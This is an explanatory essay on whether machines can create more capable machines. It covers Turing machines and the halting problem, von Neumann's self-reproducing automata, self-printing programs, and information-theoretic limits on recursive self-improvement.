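# Can a Machine Create a More Capable Machine? Self-Replication and Self-Improvement in Turing Machines and Neural Networks

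## What a machine is, and what "more capable" could mean

Researchers in the theory of computation, self-reproducing systems and artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether a machine can create another machine more capable than itself. If it can, and the new machine can do the same, improvement might continue without a human designer. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) recounts that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference already listed self-improvement among its seven topics. In the following decades, researchers built learning programs that improved for a while and then stalled, and some of them came to call the hope of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". The mathematician John von Neumann had been more hopeful in the late 1940s. He argued that machines above a critical size could produce offspring more complex than themselves. *Self-Reference in Large Language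 Models* (2026) calls this critical size the complexity threshold.

Judging between these views requires defining "machine" and "more capable." Alan Turing gave an exact definition of a machine in 1936. "More capable" has at least five reasonable meanings, and the answer depends on which one is used.

### Turing machines and their descriptions

In *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) modelled his machine on a person computing with pencil and paper. A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, each of which holds one symbol or is blank. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. A finite table of rules controls it. For each pair of state and scanned symbol, the table gives the symbol to print, the direction to move and the next state. The theory allows unlimited tape and time, so a shortage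 of either never limits what a machine can compute.

Turing's first example prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for ever, with a blank square after each digit as room for rough notes. It needs four rules:

| State | Scanned square | Prints | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | 0 | right | 2 |
| 2 | blank | nothing | right | 3 |
| 3 | blank | 1 | right | 4 |
| 4 | blank | nothing | right | 1 |

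Turing then gave a way to write any such table as a line of text. The letter D with *i* copies of A after it stands for state *i*. D with *j* copies of C after it stands for symbol *j*, where the blank is symbol 0, the digit 0 is symbol 1 and the digit 1 is symbol 2. R means a move to the right. The first rule above becomes DADDCRDAA (in state 1, on a blank, print 0, move right, enter state 2), and the whole machine becomes

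DADDCRDAA; DAADDRDAAA; DAAADDCCRDAAAA; DAAAADDRDA;

Replacing each letter and semicolon with a digit gives a whole number, 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. Either form is a *description* of the machine and determines it completely. Since a description is a string of symbols, another machine can copy it, alter it or print it from scratch. In this theory, one machine creates another by writing the other's description.

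### The universal machine

A machine can also carry out a description. A *universal machine* does this for every Turing machine: with the description of some machine M on its tape, it produces whatever M would have produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* goes through the construction in detail. One region of the tape holds M's description. Another holds a running record of M's tape, position and state. In each cycle the universal machine takes M's current state and scanned symbol from the end of the record, searches the description for the rule that begins with that pair, and writes a new entry in the record with the change that the rule requires. The work consists entirely of finding, comparing and copying strings, and one fixed table of rules is enough for it. If *s* is the description of a machine S, the universal machine U satisfies

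U(*s*, *x*) = S(*x*) for every input *x*.

S may have a far larger table than U. Universal machines can be very small. Watanabe defined one in 1961 with six states and five symbols, although it relies on a tape where one word repeats endlessly to one side of the input.

Turing machines are simple, but the more elaborate versions mathematicians have tried compute exactly the same functions. These include machines with extra tapes, machines with tapes of two or more dimensions, and machines that branch into several possible next steps. In 1936 Alonzo Church independently proposed a definition that does not mention machines, and it picks out the same functions. The *Church–Turing thesis* is the claim that a Turing machine can compute any function for which there is an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines an effective method as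 a finite list of exact instructions that yields the result in a finite number of steps, and that a person could in principle follow with paper and pencil and without ingenuity. Because the thesis equates an informal idea with a formal one, nobody can strictly prove it, but nobody has found a counterexample. What physical devices can compute is a separate question, which matters for neural networks and brains.

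### The halting problem

There are functions that no Turing machine can compute. The best-known example is the *halting problem*, which is to determine, from the description of a program and an input, whether the program will ever stop. Sayama gives the usual proof in *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem*. Suppose a machine H always answers this question correctly. H can then be used to make a machine that takes a single description *p* and determines whether program *p* halts with *p* itself as the input. This machine can be changed slightly to make a machine D that runs for ever when the answer is "halts" and stops when the answer is "does not halt". If D is given its own description, it halts exactly when it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

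Turing's proof concerned a slightly different question, whether a machine will go on printing digits for ever, and it did not use the reversal in D. He imagined a machine that tests every description in turn for this property and copies one digit from the output of each machine that passes. When it reaches its own description, it has to compute its own output up to the digit it needs to copy, so it never finishes. From this Turing deduced that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether that machine will ever print a 0.

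It is often easy to tell whether a particular program stops, and the four-rule machine above plainly never does. The proof shows only that no single procedure gives the right answer for every program. A machine that builds other machines therefore has no general test for whether a candidate successor will ever produce an answer.

### Five senses of "more capable"

A successor can exceed its parent in at least these ways:

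| Sense | The successor is more capable if it... | What can settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Range of functions | computes functions that the parent cannot | Theorems about computability |
| Algorithmic information | has a description that takes a longer program to produce | A theorem that bounds the increase |
| Proof strength | proves statements that the parent cannot | Theorems of logic |
| Speed | gives the same answers in less time | Theorems about running time, and measurement |
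| Performance on tasks | scores higher on a range of tasks within a fixed budget | Experiments, for a stated set of tasks |

The algorithmic information in a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A more capable machine can have less algorithmic information than a less capable one, so it is an unreliable measure of ability. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* compares an ideal reasoner with one that makes mistakes. A fairly short program can specify the ideal reasoner, while the flawed one may need a much longer program to reproduce each of its mistakes.

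Speed is also a separate measure of capability from range of functions. Hall notes that a faster computer can ultimately perform no functions that a slower one of the same type cannot. He then considers a machine that does human-level intellectual work 1,000 times as fast as a person. It would read a book in a second, finish a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. Hall finds it hard not to regard such a machine as strictly more powerful than a human being.

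Performance on tasks is closest to what people usually mean by capability, but it is the hardest of the five to define precisely because it depends on the tasks and the time allowed. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) describes Mahoney's attempt at a formal setting. He takes the number that a program outputs on input *t* after *t* steps, and counts it as 0 if the program is still running, even if it would have reached an excellent answer one step later.

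### What a successor can compute

If "more capable" means able to compute a wider range of functions, the answer depends on the parent, and some parents can create a successor far more capable than themselves. For example, a parent with *n* states can print the description of a universal machine when that description is *n* symbols long, writing one symbol in each state and moving right until it stops. This parent can only write that one string, so it cannot add two numbers, but the string describes a machine that can compute everything computable.

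Whoever wrote the parent's table had to know the universal machine's description already, so the example may seem like a trick. A parent that only counts avoids this problem. Every description corresponds to a whole number, so a machine that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually print the description of a universal machine. It will also print a vast number of useless descriptions and many numbers that describe no machine, and nothing in the output will show which is which.

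Once the parent is universal, no further gain of this kind is possible. Suppose that U runs a program that writes the description *s* of a successor S. With *s* on its tape, U can compute whatever S computes, because U(*s*, *x*) = S(*x*). A single program for U can produce *s* and then run it, and the same method works for every later generation. Wolfram concludes in *A New Kind of Science* that universal systems mark an upper limit on the sophistication of computations, since they can emulate even systems with a more complicated construction than their own.

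Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proved a version of this for agents that may rewrite any part of themselves, including the procedure that proposes changes and the evaluator that judges them. An ordinary machine can simulate the agent's history step by step, so if the agent eventually gives the right answer on every input, the problem was computable from the start. So no amount of self-revision will produce a solver for the halting problem.

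Only extraordinary help from outside could raise this limit. Lu's example is an agent that passes each question to a source of uncomputable answers and repeats the reply, so it can answer more questions although its code stays the same. A finite set of answers, such as training data, is not enough, because a programmer could write the same answers into an ordinary program. *Complexity and Intelligence* raises a further problem of trust by imagining a light in the sky that flashes true solutions to the halting problem. An observer who could not solve the problem could not know that the light was right, and would have to start out with faith in it.

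### The containment objection

The argument about universal machines suggests a much broader one, the *containment objection*. On this view, a parent that can build and run a successor can already do whatever the successor does, so no machine ever creates anything more capable than itself.

The objection does not apply to every parent, because the machine that prints a universal machine's description can build its successor but cannot run it. For a parent that can do both, the objection is correct about the range of functions, by the argument from U(*s*, *x*) = S(*x*). Something similar holds for algorithmic information, because a program that produces a successor also specifies it. The objection is less clearly correct about proof strength. A parent that runs a successor with stronger axioms will print the successor's theorems, but it does not thereby prove them from its own axioms.

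The objection fails as a claim about capability in general. *Complexity and Intelligence* likens it to the idea that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". An ecology may be implicit in one self-replicating strand of RNA in a tidal pool, but the ecology can do far more than the strand in any given period.

Saying that a parent machine "could already do" what its successor does leaves out, first of all, how long the parent would take. A universal machine that imitates a successor has to search through a description for every step the successor takes, so the imitation is usually much slower than the original. If the successor's advantage is faster hardware, a parent that imitates it on the old hardware loses that advantage. A machine can also get faster without limit while the range of functions it can compute stays the same. Lu describes an agent that computes the answers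 to questions 0 to *t* in advance, stores them in a table and keeps extending the table. The agent can answer more and more questions immediately, but all of them were computable before it began.

The objection also assumes that the parent has the right description to run. A universal machine can run any successor, but something has to select which one. *How to simulate everything (all at once)* describes a Turing machine that simulates all Turing machines, and through them every program in languages such as Haskell and Prolog. In a sense this machine already contains every possible successor, but nothing in its operation singles out the good ones.

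Lu gives a small example of selection. A hidden rule adds up a fixed subset of a number's last three binary digits and reports whether the sum is odd. There are eight such rules, and a parent can easily write a program for each, but it needs replies from a teacher who knows the hidden rule to identify it. Replies for the numbers 3, 5 and 6 may not be enough, because the rule that adds the last two digits and the rule that uses only the third from the end give the same replies for all three, though they differ on the number 1. Replies for 1, 2 and 4 always identify the rule. The parent can then write a successor that answers correctly for every number without the teacher. The parent could have run that program from the start, but could not identify it without the replies.

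Lu also tested programs that revise how they choose their questions, on a 12-digit version of the problem. After the mix of inputs changed, a program that revised its method had on average settled about 50% of the answers while it was still learning, compared with 9% for a program that kept its old method. Performance therefore rose with no change in the range of functions. A simple rule that picked each question by how much it would settle on the current sample did slightly better, at 53%, and used less computation, so the result is not evidence that self-revision beats ordinary good design.

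Unlimited computing power would remove the problem of time, but not always the problem of selection. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Schmidhuber acknowledges in *Goedel Machines* that even with unlimited resources, such a machine must ignore any improvement that it cannot prove beneficial from its axioms.

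## How a machine can copy itself and build something more complex

In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann (1966) remarked that two conclusions about whether machines can build others as complex as themselves contradict each other, though each seems obvious from its own examples. Machine tools suggest that they can't, since a machine tool is more complicated than the bolts it makes. A machine that assembles another seems to need a complete plan of it, as well as rules for following the plan, so it should be the more complex of the two, and each generation should be simpler than the one before. Living things suggest the opposite, since organisms produce others like themselves, and simple organisms have had far more elaborate descendants. The book combines lectures von Neumann gave in 1949 with a manuscript he left unfinished, and the logician Arthur Burks edited both after von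 Neumann's death.

Von Neumann proposed that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can only build simpler machines, but that those above it don't have this limit. By complexity he meant how difficult and involved an object's operations are. He could not measure this, so he also tried the crudest substitute, the number of parts. He thought that with one or two dozen kinds of simple part, the threshold would be in the millions of parts, but admitted he had no good estimate. He supported the idea of a threshold mainly with a design for a machine that can copy itself and also build something more complex.

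### The regress argument

The most direct way for a machine to copy itself, building from a complete plan that it carries, leads to an infinite regress. The plan is part of the machine, so it would have to include a plan of itself, which would have to include another plan, and so on.

Von Neumann put numbers on this difficulty for machines on an endless grid of square cells. Each cell is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its four neighbours. Such a grid is a *cellular automaton*, and a machine in it is a pattern of states in some region. To describe a machine that fits in a rectangle of *a* by *b* cells, von Neumann listed the state of every cell, plus six numbers for the rectangle's size and position. With commas between the numbers and a full stop at the end, and at least one cell for each number, the plan takes up at least

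(*ab* + 6) + (*ab* + 5) + 1 = 2*ab* + 12 cells.

A machine of 100 by 100 cells has 10,000 cells, but its plan needs at least 20,012. Other notations are possible, but von Neumann knew of none that directly overcame this difficulty.

### Constructor, copier and controller

Von Neumann's solution was to describe the machine without including the description itself. In his 1949 lectures, the machines float among an unlimited supply of loose parts. Burks reconstructed a list of eight kinds of part from notes on earlier lectures. Four of them produce and combine signals, and the others are a rigid girder, a welder, a cutter and a muscle that contracts. A chain of girders serves as a tape, on which a joint with a side piece stands for 1 and a bare joint for 0, so the chain can hold the description of any machine in binary.

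Write d(X) for the description of a machine X. The design has three working parts:

- The constructor A takes d(X) and builds X from loose parts, using up the description as it goes.
- The copier B takes a description of anything and produces two copies of it.
- The controller C switches B and A on in turn, ties the finished pieces together and cuts them loose.

Call the three together M, so that M = A + B + C, and give M its own description:

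| Step | What happens | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | M with d(M) |
| 1 | C switches on B, which copies the description | M with two copies of d(M) |
| 2 | C switches on A, which uses up one copy | M with one copy of d(M), and a new M |
| 3 | C ties the remaining copy to the new M and releases both | M alone, and a new M with d(M) |

The new machine has everything the old one had at the start, so it can repeat the process. The old machine ends up without a description, but Burks pointed out that a copier that makes three copies would avoid this.

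A follows the description as instructions, while B only copies it as a string of marks. This ends the regress, because d(M) has to describe only A, B and C. B gives the offspring its description, and it can copy a string of any length although its own size is fixed. Von Neumann identified this copying as the step that breaks the rule that a maker must be more complex than what it makes. The definition is not circular either, because A, B and C work for any X and are fully designed before anyone substitutes M for X.

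Von Neumann proposed that a machine copy itself from a description, although inspecting itself and copying what it found would seem simpler. He argued that probing an active machine could set off its parts and change it during the inspection, whereas a description does not change while it is being read. He also suspected that copying without a description would lead to logical contradictions like those in some self-referring definitions.

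On the grid, the parent must also place its offspring where the two will not collide, then send it a starting signal. Von Neumann stopped work on this version before finishing the tape mechanism, and Burks showed how to complete it.

### Adding a part

So far the offspring only equals its parent. Von Neumann next added a fourth part, D, which can be any machine, such as a calculator. If M carries d(M + D), it builds M + D and attaches a copy of d(M + D). The offspring has more parts than the machine that built it, and it can both reproduce and do whatever D does.

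A sceptic could reply that somebody had to supply D's description. Von Neumann conceded that, on any reasonable view, a machine's description is as complex as the machine. If the tape counts as part of the parent, the parent already contained everything that went into the offspring.

A change to the tape answers this objection. Suppose M + D carries its own description, and an accident alters the part describing D so that it describes a different machine, D′. M does not compare the tape with its own body, so it builds M + D′ and attaches d(M + D′), and all later generations have D′ too. For example, if D has ten parts and the accident inserts an instruction for an eleventh, the offspring has one more part than its parent and still reproduces. Later accidents can add more parts. The early machines did not contain a description of the later ones, because the additions came from chance events.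 A separate theorem covers how much algorithmic information a program can add without such outside help.

An accidental change in the body of A, B or C will usually stop the machine from reproducing properly. A change in the description of one of them makes the next generation sterile, but a change in the description of D leaves reproduction intact. Von Neumann noted the resemblance to biological mutations, which are often lethal but sometimes harmless and heritable.

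Because D can be any machine, this method can do more than add parts for their own sake. John Myhill later used a similar idea to describe machines whose successors prove more theorems than they do.

### The recursion theorem

Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, published in 1938, shows that a program can print its own text, although this seems to involve the same regress because the program must contain both that text and the instructions for printing it. Let *f* be any computable function that turns every program into some program. By the theorem, some program *e* behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does on every input.

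The proof is short, and this version follows Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*:

1. For any program *m*, let *s*(*m*) be the program that, on input *x*, runs *m* on *m*'s own text, takes the output as a program *p*, and then runs *f*(*p*) on *x*.
2. Writing out *s*(*m*) only means inserting *m* into a fixed template, so some program *t* does it: *t*(*m*) = *s*(*m*) for every *m*.
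3. Let *e* = *s*(*t*). On input *x*, *e* first runs *t* on *t*. The output is *s*(*t*), which is *e* itself. So *e* then runs *f*(*e*) on *x*, as the theorem requires.

The program *e* contains *t* rather than its own full text. It rebuilds that text by inserting *t* into the template, much as von Neumann's machine uses its description twice.

To get a self-printing program, let *f*(*y*) be a program that prints *y* whatever its input. The theorem then gives a program *e* that prints *e*. Yanofsky presents this as a version of von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, although the theorem covers only programs and their outputs, not the physical work of collecting parts and avoiding collisions.

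The theorem also covers programs that print something other than themselves. Let *g* be any computable way of altering a program's text, and let *f*(*y*) be a program that prints *g*(*y*). Then there is a program *e* that prints *g*(*e*), an altered version of itself. A machine can therefore produce a successor that differs from it in any way a procedure can specify. But the theorem does not guarantee that the successor will be better, or even able to reproduce, since *g* could simply delete the program's entire text.

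### A program that prints itself

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give a one-line example in the programming language Python. Without a type label that it does not need, the line is:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The first half stores the text between the outer quotation marks under the name `c`. The second half evaluates `c % c`, which uses the stored text as a template and replaces its `%r` with the same text in quotation marks. The `%%` becomes `%`, and the result is exactly the original line.

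Zhang and colleagues match the program to von Neumann's machine as follows:

| In the program | In von Neumann's machine |
|---|---|
| The stored text | The description d(A + B + C) |
| `c % c`, which fills in the template | The constructor A |
| `%r`, which inserts the text unchanged | The copier B |
| `print`, which puts out the result | The controller C |

The match is loose, because one operation in Python does the constructing and the copying together. Still, the program can take on an extra part D in the same way as the machine. This version prints its own text and then the number 4:

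```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c); print(2+2)'; print(c % c); print(2+2)
```

Suppose someone changes `2+2` to `sum(range(100))` inside the quotation marks only. The altered program still prints 4, but its offspring has the longer expression in both places. The offspring prints its own text and then 4950, and so do all its descendants. If someone changes only the expression outside the quotation marks, the altered program prints 4950, but its offspring goes back to printing 4. Damage to the quoted `print(c %% c)` can leave the offspring unable to copy itself.

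### The dispute over triviality

The shortest of these programs has only 41 characters, because the Python system does nearly all the copying. Similar examples have led to a long dispute about what von Neumann showed. He had seen part of the problem himself, since a growing crystal reproduces itself on any naive definition, yet nobody counts it as a self-reproducing machine. He suggested that real self-reproduction should include the ability to pass on mutations.

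Burks was concerned about an even simpler case, a grid whose cells are either 0 or 1 and in which a cell becomes 1 if any neighbour is 1. A single 1 then fills its surroundings with copies of itself. To exclude such cases, Burks proposed that a self-reproducing object should also be able to act as a universal machine. In 1973 Gabor Herman produced a counterexample, a cellular automaton in which a single cell meets both requirements. The grid's rule can do so much of the copying and computing that the object itself has almost nothing to do.

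In 1984 Christopher Langton dropped the requirement of universality. He required instead that an object use its stored information both as instructions to carry out and as text to copy, as von Neumann's machine did. His example is a loop that fits in a rectangle of about 150 cells. Signals circulating inside the loop make it grow an arm, which bends around and closes into a second loop containing the same signals. The design is far smaller than von Neumann's, and it achieves his aim if that aim was a machine that copies itself.

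Barry McMullin argued in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* (2000) that von Neumann wanted to know how machines could build machines more complex than themselves, repeatedly and without a fixed limit, and that self-reproduction was only part of the answer. McMullin therefore looks at sets of machines. A *constructional pathway* is a chain in which each machine builds the next, allowing for occasional changes to the machines' descriptions. For complexity to grow, a set must include machines that range widely in complexity, with pathways from the simple ones to the complex ones.

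Langton's loop does badly on this test because few changes to its signals produce anything except a loop of a different size. Von Neumann's design does much better because all the machines A + B + C + D share the same constructor, and D can be anything it can build. Small changes to the tape can therefore lead from very simple machines to very complex ones. This explains why von Neumann wanted a general constructor, even though copying alone does not need one.

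McMullin's reading also distinguishes the minimum size for self-copying from the minimum size for open-ended growth. The first can be tiny and depends on how much the surroundings contribute. The second may be much larger, and neither Langton's loop nor a one-line program gives an estimate of it.

### Self-reproduction or copying by the environment

*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, November 2026) proposes a test for whether a particular pattern reproduces itself or is only copied by its environment. McMullin's analysis does not provide such a test.

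A rule usually attributed to Edward Fredkin shows why a test is needed. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise. Every pattern multiplies under this rule. After eight steps, a five-by-five pattern has turned into four identical copies, eight cells above, below, left and right of where it started. At certain later steps there are 16 copies, then 64, and so on. However intricate the pattern is, the copying is due entirely to the rule.

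Doubrovinski's test divides an object into a code and a machine, and sets four conditions:

- The number of separate copies must eventually pass every limit. A copy counts if a short program can compute it from the parent and the parent from it, and if the surroundings alone do not account for it.
- Most random changes to the code must be recoverable from the offspring, while most random changes to the machine must leave almost no trace there.
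- A short program must be able to work out the machine from the code.
- If someone erases the machine, the code must stop multiplying.

The spreading 1s fail the first condition because they form a growing patch that never breaks up into separate copies. Patterns under Fredkin's rule fail the last condition because the rule keeps copying the rest of the pattern no matter which part someone erases as its "machine".

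The test requires experiments on the object because observation alone is not enough. Doubrovinski proves this with two simple systems. One builds each offspring's machine from the parent's code, and the other copies the parent's machine directly. If the first parent's machine matches its code, the two systems produce identical histories. If that machine is damaged, the first system still produces offspring with a sound machine, while the second produces offspring with a damaged one.

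The four conditions still admit some objects that do very little. For example, if a rule copies any code next to a special "catalyst" cell and puts a new catalyst beside each copy, a single catalyst with a long string of code could pass. Doubrovinski therefore adds a measure of how much of the reproduction the object performs. The measure is the length of the shortest proof, in one chosen formal theory, that at least one possible machine would keep the copies coming if it replaced the object's own. A simulation cannot replace the proof, because no finite run can show that copies will keep appearing for ever.

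Von Neumann's own machine may pass the test, but this is still a conjecture. Proving it would require a design that specifies every cell and an argument that successive generations never collide.

### Self-copying programs from random code

People designed all the self-copying machines and programs described so far. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested whether such programs could arise without a designer. In their main experiment, they filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The programming language has ten instructions, and any other byte does nothing. A running program can read and overwrite the memory that holds it.

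The computer repeatedly picked two programs at random, joined them end to end, ran the result for a limited number of steps and separated them again. It did not score the programs or reward copying. In about 40% of runs, programs that copied themselves over their partners appeared and spread within 16,000 rounds, abruptly changing the mixture. This also happened when the researchers switched off random mutation, so the programs' changes to themselves and each other were enough to produce the first copiers. The result depended on the programming language, and the researchers found no self-copying programs in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction.

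These programs are simpler than von Neumann's machine in that they need no constructor. The computer runs a program's bytes directly, so the same bytes serve as both description and machine, and a program that copies its bytes has already made a working offspring. The experiment shows that self-copying can begin by chance when the environment supplies the machinery for running programs, but it does not show that a general constructor like A can arise in the same way.

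### Whether complexity will grow

Von Neumann listed evolution as the last of his five main questions. He asked whether machines building other machines could progress from simple types to increasingly complicated ones, and from less efficient types to more efficient ones. He made only a few remarks on the question and noted that it needed to be stated more clearly, particularly what "efficiency" meant.

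His design shows that machines can become more complex over generations, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. An accident can delete an instruction as well as add one. A machine that loses D altogether can still reproduce, and it has less to build and copy in each generation. If greater complexity takes many generations to reach, every machine along the way must also survive and reproduce, even if the added parts become useful only much later.

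Von Neumann's machine also needs empty space on the grid in which to build. He warned that machines that run into each other may malfunction unpredictably. He thought that such conflicts might also provide a form of natural selection, but that the conditions for this could be complicated.

Von Neumann also considered changes that do not depend on accidents. A machine could contain devices that rewrite the description of D according to signals from outside, so that its offspring would inherit the effects of its experience. He thought this was a step in the right direction that still needed much work. Such a machine would also need an evaluator, or another way to select changes that improve its offspring.

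## Whether a program can produce more information than it contains

In von Neumann's design, accidents on the tape supplied the extra complexity. A program that runs without accidents or input has no such source, and a short theorem limits the algorithmic information in its output. Several writers have concluded from this theorem that a machine cannot build a better machine.

### The bound for a single program

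The algorithmic information K(*x*) of a string *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine U print *x* and halt. The programs are *self-delimiting*, which means that U can tell where each one ends. The choice of U matters little, because using another universal machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the string (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*).

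A million zeros have a small K because a short loop prints them. Most strings have no such short program. For *n* coin flips, the probability that K is *n* − *c* or less is at most 2^(−*c*), because there are fewer short programs than strings of length *n*. With 1,000 flips, the chance that K is 990 or less is at most 1 in 1,024.

Now suppose that a program of *p* bits runs without input, prints *x* and halts. It is itself a program for *x*, so the shortest one cannot be longer:

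K(*x*) ≤ *p* + *c*.

If the program is in U's own language, *c* is zero. Otherwise *c* is the length of an interpreter, which is the same for every *x*. The output can be far longer than the program, as with the million zeros, but its K cannot be much larger than *p*. The bound therefore applies to any successor whose description the program prints. According to *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, it also applies if K is the length of the shortest program with the same behaviour as the successor, because a short program can simulate the parent and then run whatever the parent prints.

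*Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008) lists a stronger claim among the arguments against recursive self-improvement (RSI), that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. Taken literally, this is false. *Re: Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008) quotes a counterexample by Peter de Blanc, in which a machine prints a copy of itself with its model number raised by one. Its descendants are all different, and only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first, so some descendant must be more complex. The first such descendant is also more complex than the parent that printed it.

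### Successive generations

A trillion generations cannot gain trillions of bits, even though each can exceed its parent by a few bits, because one program can produce the whole line. Suppose P₁ has *p* bits, and each program prints the next one and halts. Another program can then print Pₙ by starting with P₁ and repeating one step *n* − 1 times: run the current program and replace it with its output. That program contains only the text of P₁, the number *n* and a loop of fixed length.

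In binary, *n* has about log *n* digits (all logarithms here are to base 2), but U must also be able to tell where they end. One solution is to put the number of digits in front, with each of its own digits doubled, and then 01 as an end mark. For example, 1,000 is 1111101000 in binary. It has ten digits, and ten is 1010, so the code is 11001100, then 01, then 1111101000. The prefix adds about 2 log log *n* bits, a standard allowance that Doubrovinski also uses. The result is

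K(Pₙ) ≤ *p* + log *n* + 2 log log *n* + *c*.

For *n* equal to a trillion, log *n* is 39.9 and 2 log log *n* is 10.6. Apart from the constant, a trillion generations therefore add at most 51 bits, about as many as a computer uses to store six letters. Those bits only record the generation number, and everything else in Pₙ follows from P₁.

Mahoney proved a version of this for self-improving programs, as Roman Yampolskiy reports in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. In an infinite sequence of programs where each program outputs a successor that is better at a fixed goal, the algorithmic information of the *n*-th program grows no faster than log *n*. Yampolskiy infers that such programs could gain very little knowledge in practice.

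Mahoney had doubts about his definition. *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes a message in which he agreed that it does not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from a simple program whose output would improve if it ran for longer. He also wanted the term to cover only systems that use no information beyond what they start with, which excludes machine learning and evolution.

### Printing every program

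A program of a few lines that only counts will eventually print every possible successor, including some with a very large K. This does not break the bound, which applies to programs that print one result and halt. A version that halts after printing every string of a million bits is still very short, so the complete list has a very small K, even though almost every string on it has a K of about a million. *Complexity and Intelligence* makes the same point about physics, where the laws that generate a whole universe might fit into 500 bits, while a description of one planet in it would need many more.

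Specifying a particular million-bit program by its position on the list takes about a million bits, which is no shorter than the program itself. The other way is to use a test. If an evaluator of *e* bits can examine any candidate, then "print the first program that passes" is a program of *e* + *c* bits. The successor it finds has a K of at most *e* + *c*, however long its text is. The information needed to select a successor therefore has to come from its position or from the evaluator. A short evaluator reduces the information needed, but the search can take an impossibly long time because there are 2^1,000,000 million-bit candidates.

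### Why more information does not mean more ability

This bound implies that no machine can make a better machine only if a better machine needs more algorithmic information. K measures the length of a text's shortest description, not what the text does when a machine runs it. A million random bits have nearly the highest K possible for their length, but they are almost certainly useless as a program. McCabe points out that a billion computers have a K not vastly greater than that of one computer, though they are far more useful.

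A chess program of a few pages can contain the rules and an instruction to search every line of play to its end. It would play perfectly if it finished the search, but no computer could finish it. If one did, and printed a table of the best move in every position, the table would have no more algorithmic information than the program, but a successor with the table could play perfectly without searching.

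DeepMind's AlphaZero is a real example. As Finzi and colleagues point out, it learned from the rules of the game alone, and both the rules and its learning algorithm are simple to describe. The trained network is megabytes in size and plays better than any person. The bound on K still holds, because the network can be produced from that short description, given thousands of hours of computation.

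The computation adds something closer to *logical depth*, a measure Charles Bennett devised. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (Bennett, 2012) describes it as the computing time needed to produce an object from a description of nearly minimal size. Formally, a string is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than *d* steps is compressible by at least *s* bits. A million zeros are shallow, and so are a million random bits, since a program can quote them. The abstract of Bennett's 1988 paper, reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), includes the digits of π and the human body among its examples of depth.

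Leonard Adleman gave a small example in 1979, which *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) recounts. The number 2^136 + 1 has a short description and is easy to compute. Its largest prime factor also has a short description, "largest prime factor of 2^136 + 1", but computing that factor takes much more work. A random number of similar size has no short description.

Under Bennett's *slow growth law*, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process is unlikely to. A line of successors can therefore become much deeper while K hardly changes, but only through long computation. Depth does not guarantee ability, since a long, pointless calculation can also produce a deep result. Bennett's concept of a *wise* object comes closer to describing ability. A wise object is deep and makes many other interesting deep objects quick to produce, as an efficient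 table of answers to a hard problem does.

Finzi and colleagues define a related measure for an observer with limited computing time. They consider the programs that run within the time limit and choose the one that minimises its own length plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of that program is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure the observer can learn. The remaining bits look random to the observer, regardless of what produced them.

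To show that computation can create learnable structure, they trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps of a cellular automaton. They compared three rules that are equally short to write down:

| Rule | Progress of the model | Structure learned |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | soon predicted almost perfectly | little |
| 30 | made no progress | almost none |
| 54 | kept improving with more computation | much |

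So a fixed rule can give a limited observer a great deal to learn, but it can also produce only apparent noise. Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity does not ensure good performance on any particular task. They prove that epiplexity can grow without limit, but the proof guarantees only growth proportional to the logarithm of the data's length, and it assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

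### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

Algorithmic information does limit what a machine can do in one kind of task. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin showed that for every consistent formal theory able to express basic facts about programs, there is a number L such that the theory cannot prove that any specific string has a K above L. Nearly all long strings do have a K above L, so the theory cannot prove almost all the true statements of this kind.

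The proof uses the bound on output. A program can search the theory's proofs for one showing that some string has K greater than L, and print the first such string it finds. The program needs *t* bits to check proofs in the theory and about log L + 2 log log L bits to state L, so for a large enough L it is shorter than L bits. If the search succeeded, the program would print a string that the theory had proved no program this short can print. The steps of the run could be turned into a proof in the theory that the program does print the string, so the theory would contradict itself.

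The limit is surprisingly low. *The Unprovability of Consistency* estimates a limit of 2^17, or 131,072, for ordinary mathematics, allowing 10,000 instructions of ten symbols each for the proof search. For programs in Python, the limit is well under 10,000. A machine that works in such a theory could never prove that a particular successor contains more algorithmic information than the limit, even though the weights of the largest AI models take up terabytes.

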